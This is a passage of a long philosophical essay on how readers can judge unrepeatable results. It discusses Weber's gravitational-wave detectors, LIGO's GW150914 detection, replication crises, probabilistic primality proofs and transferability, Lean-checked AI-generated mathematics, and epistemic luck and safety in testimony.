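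For archaeological remains, or a tissue sample that the test uses up, Leonelli describes a standard she calls reproducible expertise. This is the expectation that any skilled investigator with the same methods and materials, at the same time and place, would have got similar results. People who handle such materials support this expectation by restricting access to vetted researchers and bringing several of them together to check one another's work. Anthropologists who live among the people they study are furthest from this standard. They expect different observers to notice different things, so they describe their own circumstances in enough detail for readers to judge how these shaped the findings.

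Harry Collins, who studied the TEA laser, agrees that most experiments are never repeated but thinks science should keep replication as an aspiration. Leonelli rejects that aspiration, partly because it encourages researchers to write general protocols that omit the local details that explain why results differ. She is right that archaeology is not bad science just because it doesn't fit the ideal. But reproducible expertise is a claim about what other people would have found, and readers need some reason to believe it. Comparing several archaeologists' independent readings of the same photographs would provide one, while the excavators' assurance that anybody would have agreed with them adds very little.

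### Weber's detectors and the experimenter's regress

A physicist who builds a TEA laser can see whether it works. Collins's best-known example of an apparatus that can't be checked this way is the detector for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that general relativity predicts. In the 1960s Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland suspended aluminium bars weighing more than a tonne and fitted them with sensors that could detect tiny vibrations. A gravitational wave should make a bar ring, but traffic and the random motion of the metal's atoms also make it vibrate. Weber therefore set up a second bar near Chicago and looked for moments when both bars rang at once. In 1969 he announced that he had found them.

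Several other groups built similar detectors and saw nothing. Weber answered that their instruments differed from his in ways that mattered. Collins thought this exposed a circle, which he called the experimenter's regress:

1. To find out whether detectable waves reach the earth, physicists need a good detector.
2. A good detector is one that registers waves if they are there and stays quiet if they are not.
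3. To know whether a detector does this, physicists must already know whether the waves are there.

If both sides are determined, more experiments do not settle the dispute, because each side can dismiss the other's experiments as incompetently done. Collins concluded that factors other than the data, including scientists' careers, reputations and hopes for future work, have to end such disputes. By the mid-1970s nearly all physicists had rejected Weber's claim.

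The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that Weber's critics had good reasons. A detector can be tested without a gravitational wave by giving the bar a small push of known energy and seeing whether it responds. The critics' detectors passed this test. Weber preferred a different method of analysing the signals, but when critics applied it to their own data, they still found nothing. He had also reported coincidences with another group's detector, but the two sets of clock times turned out to be about four hours apart, so the signals had not been simultaneous.

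Collins answered that an artificial push might not resemble a real wave, so anyone who relies on the test has assumed something about the waves. That is true, but the assumption was fairly modest, and the error over the clocks did not depend on it. Weber's case shows that scientists can reach a reasonable verdict without a repeat that everyone accepts as competent. Feest similarly answers the regress by arguing that disputes about whether a repeat was faithful force people to state assumptions they had not noticed, which they can then test separately.

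Several failed replications can also justify doubting a result when no single one is decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example from Brian Earp and David Trafimow, in which an admirer of a researcher starts with odds of 50 to 1 that a result is true. One failed replication that is twice as likely if the result is false as if it is true reduces the odds to 25 to 1. After ten failures of varying quality, the odds are 0.54 to 1, and the admirer should think the result is probably false. The calculation treats the failures as independent.

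### One magnetic monopole and one gravitational wave

Magnets normally have two poles, and cutting a magnet in half produces two smaller magnets with two poles each. Some theories predict a particle with only one pole, called a magnetic monopole. Blas Cabrera, a physicist at Stanford, looked for monopoles with a small loop of superconducting wire. If a monopole passed through the loop, the current in the wire would jump by an amount that theory predicts exactly and then stay at the new level.

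On 14 February 1982, when nobody was in the laboratory, Cabrera's instrument recorded one jump of the size expected from a magnetic monopole. An accidental jump could have been almost any size, so the match was striking. But Cabrera had only one detector and could not rule out a mechanical disturbance, so he published the event only as a candidate. He and others then built larger detectors, which recorded no monopoles.

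The gravitational wave GW150914 was also a single event. On 14 September 2015, the LIGO observatory's two detectors, in Washington State and Louisiana, recorded the same brief signal about seven thousandths of a second apart. That gap is consistent with a wave travelling at the speed of light, which would reach the two detectors at most ten thousandths of a second apart. The signal rose in pitch and then died away, as general relativity predicts when two black holes spiral together and merge. Nobody can make those black holes merge again, yet most physicists accepted the detection soon after LIGO announced it in February 2016, months before it announced a second.

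The biggest difference from Cabrera's case is that the LIGO team could measure how often noise would imitate a signal, while Cabrera had no comparable way to find out how often his loop would jump by itself. The team shifted one detector's record in time against the other's, by more than the time a wave could take to travel between the sites, so any remaining coincidences had to be noise. They repeated this with many different shifts and estimated that noise would produce a match that strong less than once in 203,000 years. The analysis covered about 16 days of data, so the chance of noise producing such a match in that time was less than about one in five million.

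This figure is the probability that noise alone would produce so strong a signal. It is not the probability that the physicists were wrong, and it does not cover a hoax or a fault common to both sites. The team investigated those possibilities separately. They checked instruments that monitored the surroundings and confirmed that nobody had injected an artificial signal, which the collaboration had done in earlier drills. LIGO therefore addressed chance, artefact and fraud, the three things Schmidt wanted a rerun to rule out, without repeating the event.

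LIGO also released the data, so outsiders could repeat the analysis. In 2017 physicists in Copenhagen argued that the noise in the two detectors looked suspiciously alike. Other researchers examined the same data and still found the signal. The detection was also easier to believe because physicists already had strong indirect evidence for gravitational waves from pairs of orbiting stars, while they had none for monopoles.

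A follower of Popper could point out that gravitational waves are a repeatable kind of event, and that detectors have recorded more than 200 since GW150914. But physicists would have been right to accept GW150914 on what they knew in early 2016 even if LIGO had then run for ten years and detected nothing more, though confidence in it would certainly have fallen. Similarly, the later searches for monopoles showed that monopoles, if they exist, are too rare for Cabrera to have had much chance of catching one, but they did not show that the jump he recorded was an accident.

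### How often published results replicate

A reader who knows little about a particular study can ask how similar studies have fared when repeated. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration published the best-known early attempt to find out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, 270 researchers attempted one direct replication of each of 100 studies that three leading psychology journals had published in 2008. Of the original studies, 97 percent had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36 percent of the replications found one. On average, the effects in the replications were about half as large as in the originals.

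Daniel Gilbert and colleagues objected that some of the replications were poor copies, including one that tested Europeans where the original had tested Americans. The project's defenders answered that the original researchers had endorsed half of the six replications that Gilbert's group singled out, and that independent ratings of similarity did not predict which replications succeeded. Selective publication probably explains more of the gap than poor copying does. By one estimate, a typical psychology study has about a 44 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, yet 92 percent of published results were significant. Many unsuccessful studies must have gone unpublished, or researchers must have reworked their analyses until they got significant results.

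Newer programmes have been broader. In 2025 the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported on experiments from Brazilian biomedical papers that used one of three common laboratory methods. More than 50 laboratories took part, and the organisers planned for three of them to repeat each experiment. They obtained valid replications of 47 experiments, and 15 to 45 percent succeeded, depending on the criterion. Tyner and colleagues tested social and behavioural claims in 2026, and 55 percent replicated.

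These replication rates can differ from the share of published claims that are true. Suppose replications succeed for 99 percent of true claims and, by luck, for 2.5 percent of false ones. A success rate of 55 percent then implies that about 55 percent of the claims are true. If the true effects are smaller than the original papers reported, perhaps only 80 percent of the replications of true claims succeed, and the same success rate implies that about 68 percent are true. The share also depends on whether a claim counts as true when the effect is real but tiny.

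A reader might reasonably start by giving an unrepeated study of the same kind somewhat better than even odds. Raising those odds because the authors reported a success would count that fact twice, since the programmes sampled only claims already reported as successes. Details that distinguish the study from the others should still move the estimate, such as a large sample or a plan that the authors published before they collected any data.

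The replication rates are a poor guide to other kinds of report. Psychologists look for a small average difference among people who vary a great deal, while the crystal laboratory reports something a technician could see in a flask. The programmes also had to choose studies that somebody could repeat. Among studies that nobody can repeat, the rate of true claims may be lower because authors run less risk of exposure, but nobody can measure that rate by replication.

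### Private belief and public standards

A person may have good reason to believe something that an institution should not act on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, gives an example in his 2007 essay *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence*. If a police commissioner tells a friend in confidence that a certain man runs the local crime syndicate, the friend would be rational to believe it and stay out of the man's way. A court should still refuse to convict the man on that basis. Courts exclude some good evidence because a state that could imprison people on a commissioner's word would soon abuse that power.

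Yudkowsky thinks science's public store of knowledge should consist of claims that people can test for themselves, so that nobody has to accept them on authority. His statement that he was wearing white socks as he wrote gave readers good evidence about his socks but did not add to science. On this view, a reader can believe an uncheckable report while agreeing that it does not belong in a textbook. The boundary is harder to draw than the example suggests, though, because GW150914 is in the textbooks, and the public can analyse the data from it but cannot repeat the event.

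Governments have tried to write such standards into rules. In January 2021 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule that gave more weight to studies of how harm depends on dose if the underlying data were available for independent checking. Supporters argued that people who bear the cost of a regulation should be able to examine the science behind it. Opponents replied that many of the most important air pollution studies use confidential medical records. One of these is the Harvard Six Cities study, which linked fine particles to earlier death. An outside institute reanalysed its data under a promise of confidentiality and confirmed the main findings in 2000.

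A federal judge in Montana vacated the rule within a month, after the new administration asked him to. He did so because the EPA had wrongly treated the rule as internal procedure, so he did not decide whether the standard was good.

President Trump's order "Restoring Gold Standard Science", of May 2025, covers federal agencies generally. It lists nine features of good science, including reproducibility, transparency, openness about uncertainty and a willingness to accept negative results. It tells agencies to release the data and models behind influential findings, within legal and practical limits. Many replication researchers have asked for these things for years, and the poor results of the large replication programmes are a serious justification for the order.

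Critics objected mostly to the order's enforcement. It has officials chosen by political appointees handle alleged violations, and thousands of scientists signed an open letter warning that the government could use this to discard findings it disliked. No study is perfectly reproducible or free of uncertainty, so an official who wanted to reject one could always find a respectable reason.

A rule could respect both sides' valid concerns. An agency can reasonably give less weight to a study whose authors could share their data but will not. It has much less reason to do so when the authors must protect patients' records and have let independent analysts inspect them. Treating the two cases alike makes the agency's conclusions less accurate, because it discards evidence for reasons unrelated to whether the findings are true. Waiting for better evidence can also do harm, because people keep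 breathing the air in the meantime.

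## Arguments that a reader can check without trusting the author

Mathematicians can often check a result without repeating the work that led to it. If someone claims that 8,051 is 83 times 97, a reader can multiply the two numbers, whether the author found them by a clever method or by guessing. Readers can rarely check experimental reports this way, because they don't have the materials, such as the crystals that a report describes. Some mathematical evidence can't be checked this way either. The standard example is a test for prime numbers that relies on random choices, which philosophers have argued about since the 1990s.

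### A test for primes that uses chance

A prime is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide exactly. Other whole numbers above 1 are composite. Trying every possible divisor of a very large number takes far too long, so people usually turn to the Miller-Rabin test, which Michael Rabin published in 1980 and based on earlier work by Gary Miller. To test an odd number n:

1. Subtract 1 from n and halve the result until it is odd, counting the halvings.
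2. Pick a number at random between 2 and n − 2, called the base.
3. Raise the base to the odd number from step 1, divide by n and keep the remainder.
4. Square the remainder, divide by n and keep the new remainder. Do this up to one time fewer than the number of halvings.
5. The base passes if the first remainder is 1 or if any of the remainders is n − 1.

In Rabin's primality test, a prime number n passes for every base, so a single failure proves that n is composite. A composite number can also pass, but Rabin proved that it fails for a randomly chosen base with a probability of at least 3/4. Hamami's *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* compares this to drawing from an urn in which either all the balls are white or more than three quarters are black. One black ball proves that they are not all white, while a long run of white balls, with each put back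 before the next draw, makes it very likely that they are.

A composite number therefore has at most a 1 in 4 chance of passing one round, and at most a 1 in 4<sup>20</sup> chance (about 1 in 1.1 trillion) of passing twenty. To judge how likely n is to be prime, a reader still has to combine this chance with a starting belief. Someone who began with odds of a million to one against n being prime should end with odds of at least 1.1 million to one in favour. Ten more rounds would multiply those odds by about a million.

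The number 65 is 5 × 13. Halving 64 six times gives 1, so the first remainder is the base itself and the rest of the test is repeated squaring. Base 2 gives the remainders 2, 4, 16, 61, 16 and 61. None of them is 64, which shows that 65 is composite. But 65 passes with base 8, because 8 squared is 64. It also passes with base 18, because 18 squared is 324, which leaves 64 after division by 65. The squares of 47 and 57 leave 64 too, so 65 passes with those bases as well.

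Among bases between 2 and 63, 65 passes the primality test only with 8, 18, 47 and 57. Four bases drawn at random would all pass about once in 58,000 attempts, but someone who wanted 65 to look prime could try every base and publish only those four. The published calculations would be correct and identical in both cases, so a reader who sees only them cannot tell whether the bases were drawn at random or chosen because they pass. This hardly matters for 65, which is obviously divisible by 5, but a 300-digit number may have no factor that is so easy to find.

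Agreeing on the bases in advance, for instance by taking them from the digits of pi, helps only if the author cannot choose the number. If everyone had agreed to use base 2 alone, an author could present 2,047, which passes the test with base 2 although it is composite (23 × 89). The reader needs to know that the number and the bases were chosen independently.

### Fallis's challenge

Mathematicians do not accept repeated passes of a probabilistic primality test as proof that a number is prime. They will use numbers that have passed such tests for encryption, but they add a number to the list of largest known primes only when somebody has a deductive proof, whose conclusion must be true if nobody made a mistake. Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, asked what they gain by refusing to count the tests as proof and could not find a satisfying answer.

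Mathematicians accept trial division, which tries every divisor up to the square root, as a proof that a number is prime, but they don't accept the Miller-Rabin test, which uses randomly chosen bases. Greater certainty does not explain this preference. For a number just above a trillion, trial division can take a million divisions, any of which could go wrong. Twenty rounds of Miller-Rabin take fewer than 2,000 multiplications, each followed by a division. Fallis argued that because the random test involves so many fewer steps, it can be less likely to mislead overall, even after adding the chance that unlucky bases make a composite number look prime.

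Mathematicians also accept proofs that are very long or incomplete. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of one kind of algebraic structure, runs to about 10,000 pages in hundreds of publications, and no single person has followed all of it. Kurt Gödel published his second incompleteness theorem in 1931 with only an outline of the proof, and the first detailed proof appeared in 1939.

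Fallis considered whether mathematicians prefer deductive proofs to random tests because proofs are easier to correct. A doubtful reader can check a proof line by line, but mathematicians took eleven years to find the error in Alfred Kempe's "proof" that four colours are enough for any map. Someone who doubts a random test can draw more bases and will very probably expose a composite number at once. The preference also can't be explained by saying that proofs show why a result is true, because trial division is deductive and explains very little. Fallis allowed that mathematicians might value deduction for its own sake, or might especially dislike being wrong through bad luck, but he found neither explanation satisfying, since it is hard to see why one source of error should matter so much more than another.

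### Transferability and the replies to it

Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, conceded Fallis's points about certainty but proposed transferability as a different benefit. He defined a proof as transferable if and only if "the sequence of propositions itself constitutes the proof" and how its author generated them is not essential. A competent expert who considers the steps will be convinced, even if she thinks the author is a fool or a liar. A transferable proof can have gaps if experts can fill them in, and it can be very long, because no particular step has to be taken on trust.

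The four bases for 65 fail this condition, since the reader would also have to know how the author picked them. Easwaran accepts that an author who drew the bases personally may be entirely reasonable in concluding that a number is prime. Transferability benefits the community, because nobody needs special authority and later mathematicians can look for old mistakes when the whole argument is in print. Easwaran leaves open whether this benefit is worth the results that mathematicians give up by insisting on transferability.

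The same test can also produce a transferable result. When base 2 shows that 65 is composite, anyone can redo the six remainders, and it does not matter why the author tried base 2. Only the verdict "prime" depends on how the author chose the bases. Easwaran describes a similar case, in which researchers use strands of DNA to search a network for a route that visits every point exactly once. If the strands yield a route, a reader can trace it on a diagram, but if they yield nothing, the reader has only the researchers' word that they made enough strands and mixed them properly.

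Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, thought Easwaran had misunderstood what an author passes on to readers. Suppose an author writes that 2<sup>6,972,593</sup> − 1 is prime and adds that she ran 100 rounds of Miller-Rabin. The remark about the 100 rounds is history, like a remark that she first proved a lemma in another way, and nobody expects to verify history by thinking about mathematics. According to Jackson, she passes on the claim together with a way to check it. Readers can pick their own bases and run the test until they are convinced.

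Easwaran had already objected that a reader's run would use different bases, so it would be a different proof. Jackson answered that ordinary proofs have the same feature. A mathematician who reads that 3/10 is less than 4/13 may check it by cross-multiplying or by comparing decimals, and either method is acceptable.

Jackson is right about primality, since a reader with a laptop can test a 300-digit number in less than a second. But this shows only that the test is easy to rerun, not that a reader who distrusts the author should give any weight to the author's own run.

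When Fallis returned to the question in 2011, he agreed that mathematicians' goals as a group are critical to understanding their methods, but he argued that the goals that transferability serves do not explain a complete rejection of randomized proofs. Jackson's point partly supports his argument, because a community whose members can all rerun a test would lose little by accepting it.

In *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, D'Alessandro challenged Easwaran's criterion by arguing that mathematicians regularly accept proofs that are not transferable. Grigori Perelman's papers of 2002 and 2003 earned him credit for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, even though they contained mistakes, which other mathematicians could repair with his methods. Such a proof does not convince by its content alone, because the reader has to notice the errors and work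 out how to fix them. Interviews with seven mathematicians suggest that referees seldom check every line, and instead ask whether each part is believable and read closely where something surprises them.

D'Alessandro concluded that an acceptable proof need only be corrigible, meaning that it is right in outline and that experts could fix its errors with methods they already have. Both conditions are necessary. Any teacher could easily fix a calculus student's half-remembered attempt at a textbook theorem, but nobody would accept the attempt as a proof. D'Alessandro kept Easwaran's requirement that a reader be able to evaluate every step, but dropped the requirement that the proof be correct as it stands. This weaker standard still excludes the random test, because an expert cannot tell by studying the number 18 whether somebody drew it at random.

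Hamami gives a separate reason for rejecting randomized proofs, which applies even to the person who ran the test. If she knows from twenty passes that n is prime, she can deduce that any other base she might draw will also pass. This resembles claiming to know, before the draw, that a particular lottery ticket will lose, and most philosophers deny that the odds alone can give anyone such knowledge. Even if this objection is right, she is still justified in being extremely confident that n is prime. The objection also does not explain why other readers should be less confident than she is, which was Easwaran's concern.

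### When no rerun is available

Jackson's reply depends on readers being able to rerun the test easily. Suppose that each round took a year on the only machine able to do it. Readers could not draw their own bases, so they would mainly need to know the history that Jackson set aside as irrelevant, and they would have to trust a claim about how the author produced the evidence. This is an inference from the two papers. Neither states it in this general form, although Easwaran says that readers of experimental papers must rely on the authors' word that the experiment happened as described.

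Doubt about the author also limits how strong the evidence can be. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the author picked the bases to make a composite number pass, and that such an author would always succeed. A composite number would then pass every published round about 1 percent of the time, however many rounds there were. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 100, not the more than a trillion calculated from the test alone. Running 200 rounds instead of twenty would not raise it, but having the reader choose the bases would.

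Readers of the crystal report are in much the same position, because no amount of detail about the successful run can show that it was the laboratory's only attempt.

### Results that survive an unrepeatable origin

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors of 2<sup>67</sup> − 1, a 21-digit number. They are 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that finding them took him three years of Sundays. A reader has only testimony for that work, but can check the result in a few minutes by multiplying the factors with a pencil. The check doesn't depend on how Cole found the factors, so it would work even if he had been lucky or had stolen them from a colleague.

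A machine-checked proof extends this advantage to arguments too long for a person to follow comfortably. Its author writes every step in a formal language such as Lean, and readers can run a program that checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. They still rely on the program and the computer, which is why Easwaran counted computer proofs as borderline cases, but many people can test both on other proofs. Some cryptographic proofs about AI models are designed to let people check claims about a computation in a similar way.

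Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement in the file. The twin prime conjecture, for example, holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. If someone wrote "by at most 2" instead, a pair could consist of the same prime twice. The statement would then follow easily from Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, and Lean would accept the proof. A person therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, though it can require an expert.

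Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show who had the idea behind it. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an internal model, each with a formal proof in Lean (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026). Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They covered 372 families of related results, and the company said they included solutions to hundreds of open questions. Outsiders cannot repeat the work that produced the manuscripts because they have no access to the model and, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI did not publish the prompts. If the arguments are transferable,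 readers should still be able to check whether the theorems are true.

About 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A reader can run the check on these and then see whether the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions, shows why the comparison matters. It came with a Lean proof in September, but a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that this proof did not correspond to the written one, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, a reader has good grounds for believing the theorem,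 but a mathematician who studies the paper to learn the method is studying an argument that Lean has not checked.

The other 58 percent have only ordinary written arguments, and OpenAI warned that some could have flaws. The first serious flaws became known within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. The company withdrew all three, leaving 719. It also revised 14 others to correct problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

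These corrections were possible because the arguments were public, and by D'Alessandro's standard a manuscript that experts can correct may still be acceptable, but someone has to be able to understand it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Another mathematician could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Such an argument may be transferable in principle but convince hardly anyone in practice.

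Published accounts contain much more about errors than about confirmations. Infobae's article, dated 29 November, still gives the Lean share as about 42 percent and does not say how many results outside mathematicians have confirmed. According to the article, Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Until specialists have checked a manuscript that has no Lean proof, a reader from outside the field has little more to go on than Sutherland's general expectation and OpenAI's word. That may justify believing that a typical result is probably right, but it is a poor basis for relying on any particular result.

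OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. This selection does not matter for a theorem with a sound Lean proof, because failures on other problems cannot make a valid proof invalid. It matters more for the remaining manuscripts, because a model that attempts thousands of problems will probably produce some wrong arguments that look right, and these can get through a selection based on how convincing they look. Anyone who wants to know how often the model succeeds needs the failures as well. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model could not solve.

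Later, on 26 October, the company announced that its model had produced a 1,147-page proof that Yang-Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematicians' sense. According to the Hindustan Times article, a committee of five physicists is keeping the whole proof private until they are convinced that it is correct. Their caution is understandable after the withdrawals, but for now the claim rests on testimony, as the crystal report does, even if every step would convince an expert who was allowed to read it.

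## Luck in obtaining a result and luck in believing it

A woman looks at a clock that reads five and believes that it is five o'clock. She has no reason to doubt the clock, but it stopped exactly twenty-four hours earlier and only happens to be right. Fett (2018), in *Do Safety Failures Preclude Knowledge?*, credits Bertrand Russell with publishing an early version of this case in 1948. Her belief is justified and true, yet most philosophers would deny that she knows the time, because the same clock would have misled her an hour earlier.

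A reader of the crystal report could be in her position. Suppose the laboratory photographs its flasks automatically, and the camera has been sending the same old picture of crystals every morning for a week. The technician reports from the picture that the mixture set, and this time it did. The reader is lucky that her belief is true. If the recipe works only once in fifty attempts, the laboratory was also lucky to get the result. Either kind of luck can occur without the other.

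### Kinds of luck in a belief

Until this century nearly all epistemologists agreed that knowledge excludes luck, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*. But luck affects almost everything people believe, so the principle seemed to imply that they know very little. In a 2005 book, Duncan Pritchard answered that only some kinds of luck are incompatible with knowledge.

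Luck in having the evidence, called evidential luck, does not prevent knowledge. Madison's *On The Possibility of Knowledge Through Unsafe Testimony* gives the example of someone who happens to notice an accurate poster for a play reading that evening. This person could easily have walked past the poster, but having seen it, they know about the reading. Similarly, a chemist can learn from a report she found only because a colleague left it on the photocopier.

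Veritic luck is luck that a belief is true, given how it was formed. In Madison's second version of the example, a faulty printer puts a random date and time on the poster, and a play reading happens to take place then. Someone who trusts the poster has a true belief about when the reading is, but doesn't know it. The same is true of the woman who reads the time from a stopped clock.

A belief is true by reflective luck, Pritchard's third kind, if its truth looks like an accident given only what the believer could work out by thinking about her own reasons. The usual example is a worker who reliably separates male chicks from female ones but has no idea how she does it, or whether she does it well. Externalists can say that she knows which chicks are male, while internalists are more doubtful. *How lucky can you get?* (Goldberg 2007) uses the distinction between veritic and reflective luck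 to classify cases of testimony and to work out what kinds of epistemic standing a speaker can pass on to a hearer. Most readers of uncheckable reports have some reflective luck, since they can't work out by reflection whether, for example, a camera used in the study was working.

### Safety

Philosophers often define the absence of veritic luck as safety. A belief is safe if a belief formed in the same way could not easily have been false. Ernest Sosa made the condition well known in 1999. Philosophers explain "easily" using possible worlds, which are ways things might have been. A world is close to the actual one if little would have to change to bring it about. A true belief is safe if it is also true in all the close worlds where the person forms it in the same way. Some slightly weaker versions allow a few errors in worlds that are close but not very close.

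The woman's belief about the time fails this test, because in one close world she looks at the clock at four and it still reads five.

The words "in the same way" are essential. Madison, adapting an example from Robert Nozick, imagines a father who sees that his daughter is well. If he had not seen her, he would have telephoned his wife, who would have said the girl was well even if she had a cold, to stop him worrying. He could easily have formed a false belief, but not by looking at his daughter, so his actual belief is safe.

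A safe belief also differs from a highly probable one. Someone with one ticket in a large lottery can be almost certain of losing. But according to Pritchard, whom Fett quotes, the world in which the ticket wins is very close, because only a few coloured balls would have to fall differently. A belief in losing based only on the odds is therefore unsafe, which fits the common view that the holder does not know the ticket will lose. The holder can come to know this by reading the result in a carefully edited newspaper, even if newspapers misprint results more often than any one ticket wins. A reader deciding how strongly to believe a report needs the probabilities and cannot use safety instead.

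### A true story among false denials

*The Gettier Literature* (2007), a seminar handout of counterexamples to definitions of knowledge, retells a case by the American philosopher Gilbert Harman in which a reader is lucky to miss misleading evidence. Smith reads a true newspaper account of a political assassination, written by an entirely trustworthy reporter who saw it happen. To prevent a panic, the victim's associates fill the media with false reports that he survived. Nearly everyone hears and believes these reports, but by a fluke Smith doesn't hear them.

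Smith's belief is justified because he has a good source and no defeater. It is harder to say whether he knows that the victim is dead. The handout's verdict is that he doesn't, with a question mark beside it.

Safety gives little support to that verdict. The reporter watched the killing, so a belief Smith formed by reading her story could hardly have been false. He could easily have heard the denials and given up his belief, but that is only a risk of losing a true belief. If Smith lacks knowledge, the reason must be something other than veritic luck.

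One candidate is a defeater that he hasn't discovered. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Klein proposed that a true statement defeats a person's justification if adding it to the person's evidence would leave the belief unjustified. "The media are full of denials" is such a statement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson in which a teacher sees his student Tom Grabit steal a library book. The teacher doesn't know that Tom's mother has said that Tom was thousands of miles away and that his identical twin was in the library. The mother is delusional, the twin doesn't exist, and she was talking to herself. The fact that she said this also meets the definition, but it would be absurd to say that it stops the teacher from knowing who took the book.

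The two cases seem to differ mainly in how easily the believer could have come across the misleading evidence. That is a matter of degree, which may be why people hesitate over Harman's case. It is at least as natural to say that Smith knew about the death and was lucky not to be talked out of believing it.

Something similar could happen with the crystal report if the laboratory's owner falsely announced that the flask was dirty, to put competitors off. A chemist who missed the announcement would still be justified in believing the report. If she heard the announcement, she would have a defeater and should become less confident. If she then learned that the owner would have said this whatever had happened in the flask, the announcement would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and her confidence should return, however many newspapers had repeated it. Other chemists who believed the announcement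 would reasonably refuse to count the result as established, so she may know something that her profession has good reason to reject.

### Knowledge from a careless statement

Goldberg (2005), in *Testimonial knowledge through unsafe testimony*, argued that a hearer can form a safe belief by relying on a statement that could easily have been false. In his example, Frank normally pours away his leftover milk after breakfast but leaves the empty carton in the fridge until noon. His sister Mary, who is visiting, sees the carton late in the morning and tells her son Sonny that there is milk in the fridge. She is right only because Frank forgot to pour the milk away that day. Frank is in the kitchen and hears her, and he would have corrected her at once if the carton had been empty.

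On most views, Sonny is justified in believing his mother, Mary, who has an ordinary reason for what she says. The disagreement is about knowledge. Goldberg held that Mary's statement was unsafe because it would have been false on most mornings, but that Sonny's belief was safe because Frank would have spoken up if it had been.

Jennifer Lackey objected that when Sonny first forms his belief, he has only Mary's word, so the belief is unsafe. Frank's silence makes it safe a moment later, but by then the belief no longer depends on testimony alone. Madison instead replied to Goldberg that if Frank's presence protects Sonny's belief, it also protects Mary's statement, because Frank would have corrected a false one.

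Goldberg's other example is a baseball fan called Ralph, who always says that the Yankees won. When the newspapers report a win, he relies on them and speaks confidently. When they report a loss, he relies on wishful thinking and speaks less confidently. Joan knows this and believes him only when he sounds confident. Madison points out that Joan depends partly on her knowledge of Ralph's habits, and that Ralph's statement is safe when he takes it from a reliable newspaper.

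In *Testimony, testimonial belief, and safety*, Charlie Pelling agrees that Goldberg's examples are open to objection but defends Goldberg's conclusion with a new example. Farmer Fred hears a rustle in the bushes, assumes without good reason that it is Randy, and shouts that Randy is trespassing. The rustle could easily have been an animal. But Fred's land extends further than his voice carries, so if Randy can hear the shout, he must be trespassing. According to Pelling, Randy's belief is safe and rests wholly on Fred's words. Madison answers that the belief is safe only because of where the two men are standing, which is not part of what Fred said.

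Madison concludes that nobody can get a safe belief solely from unsafe testimony, and that a statement can make a belief safe only in combination with its surroundings. The second conclusion is more useful to readers of reports, and it doesn't depend on how strictly people define testimonial belief. In an active field, competitors do for readers what Frank does for Sonny. A careless paper that nobody has corrected after a year of close attention may support a safe belief, while the same paper on the day it appears may not. Readers of an uncheckable report usually lack this protection, unless somebody else was in the laboratory that night and would speak up.

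Some readers can also be in Joan's position. A chemist who knows that the laboratory writes "we observed" only when someone looked in the flask, and "we obtained" when its staff are guessing, can learn things from its reports that a newcomer can't.

In *Testimony, Transmission, and Safety*, Horvath (2008) used the idea of safety in a related argument about where testimonial knowledge comes from. Lackey had argued that people can learn something from testimony that nobody knew before. Horvath offered a counterexample to a weaker claim that Lackey's argument leaves open, that somebody in the chain must have access to a source of knowledge other than testimony.

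### Knowing about a fluke

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game of euchre in which Dylan guesses that the top card of a shuffled 32-card pack is the jack of hearts. The dealer turns it over, and it is. Dylan doesn't know this when he guesses, but he knows it once he sees the card. Seeing the card doesn't make it a less improbable draw, but it gives Dylan a way of telling which card it is.

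A reader can know about a lucky laboratory result for the same reason. Suppose the recipe works once in fifty attempts, the camera is working, and the reader sees the picture. If the run had failed, as it easily could have, the picture would have shown a clear liquid and she would not have believed that there were crystals, so her belief is safe even though the result was a fluke.

However, the record of a rare result has to be very reliable, as with Price's single black ball among 99 white ones. If an automatic log records the wrong outcome in one run in 100, only about 67 percent of this recipe's recorded successes are genuine. If the log is wrong in one run in 10,000, the figure rises to about 99.5 percent.

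### What one success shows about the method

The picture of the flask can settle whether the run succeeded that night, but it gives only limited support to the claim that the method usually succeeds.

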